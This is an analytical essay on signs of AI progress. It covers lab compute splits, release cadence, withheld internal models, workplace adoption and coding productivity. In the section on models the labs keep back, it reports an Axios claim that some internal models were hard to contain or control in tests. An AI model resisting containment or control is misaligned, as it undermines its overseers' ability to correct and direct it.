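How a lab divides its compute is a more direct test of the turn to deployment than how much it buys. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development (R&D), and less than a third to serving customers. The table compares this split with Epoch AI's estimates for three companies and with the estimates for OpenAI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026).

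| Company | Period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | – | – | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | over $4.4 billion | under $3.0 billion | over 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

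Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the R&D share didn't fall. The 2025 figures are less reliable because Epoch AI took them from press reports and inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin.

If both sets of figures count costs in the same way, Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in 2025 and less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026. That would help to explain how its sales grew so fast without drawing compute away from research. Savings on inference can fund capability work, as they did for the Chinese labs that put theirs into larger models. But the spending split covers only the first half of the year, so it can't show what the extra short-term compute in the third quarter was for. A company short of capacity for its customers might well have bought it to serve them.

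OpenAI used a smaller share of its compute for R&D in 2025 than in 2024, and a larger share to serve customers. But Epoch AI estimates that its total capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to 1.74 million during 2025. If half of the later capacity, equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, went to research, OpenAI's research compute more than doubled, even assuming that all its earlier capacity had gone to research.

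Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a lab should spend comparable amounts on training and inference if it can trade one against the other, so an even split isn't a sign of retreat. The more customers a lab has, the more it gains from training a small model for longer. On this theory, Z.ai's 95% probably reflects how few customers it had in early 2025 more than an unusual commitment to research.

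### What counts as research

R&D compute is a loose measure of work on capability. It includes experiments on more efficient attention and the distillation of small models, so a lab could switch entirely to efficiency research without changing the share of its compute that goes to R&D. None of the published accounts separates capability research from efficiency research, and the same experiment often serves both.

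The cost of training released models would be a poor substitute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated it for three companies with the formula

cost = operations / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip hour,

where chip speed is the maximum number of operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of it that training achieves. For a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips that manage 9.89 × 10¹⁴ a second, 25% utilisation and a price of $2 an hour give about 11 million chip hours and $22 million. Within the ranges that Denain and Wu consider plausible for ordinary training, the same run could cost anything from $12 million to $56 million.

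Denain and Wu's central estimates are that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went to work such as trial runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A lab could therefore halve the cost of its released models while its total research spending rose. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that is probably a little low because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove video research from the total.

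OpenAI's results also don't look like those of a company that has stopped developing its product and is just selling it. Its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, while revenue rose only from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Some of that loss comes from stock-based pay and the cost of serving free users, so it doesn't measure research spending.

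In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In the November version of the filing, Anthropic added a warning that it may soon reach a threshold in its safety policy, at which AI makes two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. It says no existing model has been found to reach this threshold. A company selling shares has a reason to promise growth, and risk warnings tend to list whatever might conceivably happen, so the filing is decent evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do but much weaker evidence that it will succeed.

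### More cheap models, and more frontier models

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), ranked it third overall and found that it scored in line with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. The lower cost suggests a turn to efficiency, but the top benchmark score had also risen recently. Three weeks earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on the Intelligence Index, nine points above Gemini 4 Argon.

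Other labs also launched cheap models alongside their flagships. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October and had added the low-cost Muse Ember by 9 November. Anthropic sells Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 below Opus 5.5 and released Fable 5.2 above them in November.

The number of cheap models has grown, but frontier releases haven't become less frequent. Between June and November 2026, seven models, including Carbon, took or shared first place on the Intelligence Index. Counting only the share of cheap models among all releases could make a wider product range look like a shift away from frontier models.

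Frequent releases are not good evidence of fast progress, because a lab can divide one improvement among three models. Labs also have a commercial reason to release models often, since they can distil a strong model into a cheap one and sell it to customers who would never have paid for the original.

### Models that the labs keep back

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test. Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place, and labs may have stronger models that no outsider can use. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios said that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and that staff were debating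 whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

If the delay between a model's completion and its release stays the same, public scores show the right rate of progress at the wrong date. A growing delay also distorts the rate. If d is the number of years by which the delay lengthens in one year,

public rate of progress = internal rate × (1 − d).

Suppose a lab's best internal model gains 15 points a year on a capability scale, and the delay before release grows from three months to nine during one year. Then d is 0.5, and the best public model gains only 7.5 points that year. Outsiders would see progress halve even though the lab's internal progress had not slowed. If the lab stopped releasing better models, d would be 1 and the best public score would not rise.

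By the same formula, shorter release delays make progress look faster. A lab that cuts its delay from nine months to three appears to progress at 22.5 points a year, so some of the fast public progress in 2026 could come from quicker releases. Nobody outside the labs has a good series of these delays, and the 218 days OpenAI waited to release GPT-4 is a single, old data point.

Axios's account is limited because its sources work for the companies. Some employees want tighter rules, and both companies are preparing to sell shares to investors, who may like the idea of a stronger model in reserve. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company gave a score in its reply, and "far more powerful" doesn't correspond to any number of points.

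Withheld models shouldn't be used to explain away every plateau in public scores. If scores stalled for a year, anyone could claim that progress was continuing in secret. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could check that claim, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has agreed to embed some evaluators.

### Who uses AI at work

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms it is over 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. The share of employees using AI can be higher than the share of businesses because a large company whose staff all use it counts as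 one business but thousands of employees.

These surveys count AI users but don't measure how much each one uses. A business that runs an agent all night counts as one user, even though the agent can consume more tokens than a whole office of people asking questions. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, far faster than the number of businesses using AI, so existing AI users must be paying for much more use of its models or switching to Anthropic from competitors.

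McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, found in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This is probably the best figure to support the view that the technology has stalled, but it only counts whether companies report an effect, not how large the effect is. If every company in the 37% had gone from a 1% gain in profit to a 5% gain, the figure would be the same. It also depends on what managers can trace to AI. When a firm's competitors adopt the same tool, the benefit may go to customers as lower prices and never appear in any firm's profit.

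### From 180% more code to 30% more software

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple model shows how both numbers can hold. If coding takes a fraction f of the work behind a release, and AI makes it s times as fast while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

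1 / (1 − f + f/s).

A 180% rise means s is 2.8. With f at 36%, the formula gives 1.30, a 30% rise in releases. The other 64% of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users, takes as long as before. These numbers are only illustrative, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, and 180% is the top of the study's range.

If coding models improved without limit, f/s would shrink to zero, but releases would still rise by only 56%. After a few years of rapid progress in coding, a chart of software releases would look flat even if capability hadn't plateaued, because the work that models hadn't taken over would limit releases.

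Slow effects would be more worrying if models were supposed to be doing all of that other work already, because they would be evidence that capability was narrower than benchmarks suggest, which is a different problem from a stall. Effects also take time to appear. A company has to choose a model, connect it to its systems and change people's jobs, so a survey in the summer of 2026 mostly measures what firms did with models from 2025. The lack of extra downloads is harder to explain by delay or bottlenecks, and may mean that people didn't want much more software.

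### The "good enough" dispute

In mid-2026, Olivia Moore, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that better models bring diminishing returns for many tasks. Her firm invests in AI start-ups, including some that build products on other companies' models and would benefit if cheap models were good enough. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, replied that people had been saying this since GPT-4.

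Ball's reply is a good argument against the prediction that demand for stronger models will soon disappear, since anyone who stopped at GPT-4 in 2023 would have missed agents that write software for hours. It is a weaker argument against Moore's claim about particular tasks, which could have been true every time. GPT-4 may well have been good enough to tidy up an email, and it would still be good enough today. Moore also limited the claim to many tasks, so there could be others where a better model is very valuable.

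The two mostly disagree about which tasks will make up the market. Plenty of harder work is left to hand over to AI, since no model met the standard for employees on any of Epoch AI's staff tasks.

Anthropic's third quarter is a small test of whether models are already good enough for most paying customers. If they were, a better model from a rival shouldn't have hurt Anthropic much. Mowshowitz attributes part of its slower growth to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors' in practical use. He says that users disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions customers' objections to Fable's data retention and a possible seasonal dip. The discounts had some effect too. Outsiders can't separate these causes, but customers who cared only about price would have had little reason to leave for Astra.
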